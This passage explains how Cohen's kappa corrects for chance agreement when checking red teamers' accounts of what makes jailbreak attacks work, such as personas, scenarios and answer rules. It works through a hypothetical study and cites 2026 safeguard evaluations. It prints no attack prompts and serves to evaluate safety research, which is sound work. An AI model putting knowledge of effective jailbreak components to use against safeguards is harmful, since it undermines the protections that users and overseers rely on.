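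| Persona | 50% | 40% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
| Scenario | 30% | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Answer rules | 20% | 30% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |

If the red teamers' choices had nothing to do with the measured effects, they would still match on 20 + 9 + 6 = 35% of attacks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the red teamers' explanations match the measured causes on 55% of attacks, then κ = (0.55 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.31. That is about 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is much less impressive than being right more than half the time. With 200 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.41, so the explanations would clearly be better than chance. With only 50 attacks, the interval would be about 0.10 to 0.52.

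Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person and an automated grader agreed on 56% of the replies that the grader had judged inconsistently across repeated attempts. Kappa was 0.01, so they agreed about as often as expected by chance. In the image study, 80% agreement gave a kappa of 0.594. *JailMeter* (2026) uses Fleiss' kappa, a related measure that allows more than two raters.

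Errors in the ablation would also lower the red teamers' score. If the reruns identified the most important part correctly 80% of the time, a red teamer who was always right would match them on 80% of attacks, giving a kappa of about 0.69 at the same chance rate. Many errors would come from prompts in which two parts matter about equally. For those, the study should accept either answer or rely on the predictions about edited prompts.

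Kappa also doesn't replace the comparison with outsiders, because it only corrects for random matches, and a simple strategy can match more often than random guessing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested a probe of a model's activations against human labels and found 66.7% agreement, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 60.6%. In the invented study, always naming the persona would match on 40% of attacks, and people who read only the prompts would probably do better. If they matched on 106 of the 200 attacks, compared with the red teamers' 110, the red teamers' kappa would still be well above zero, but their lead of four attacks could easily be luck.
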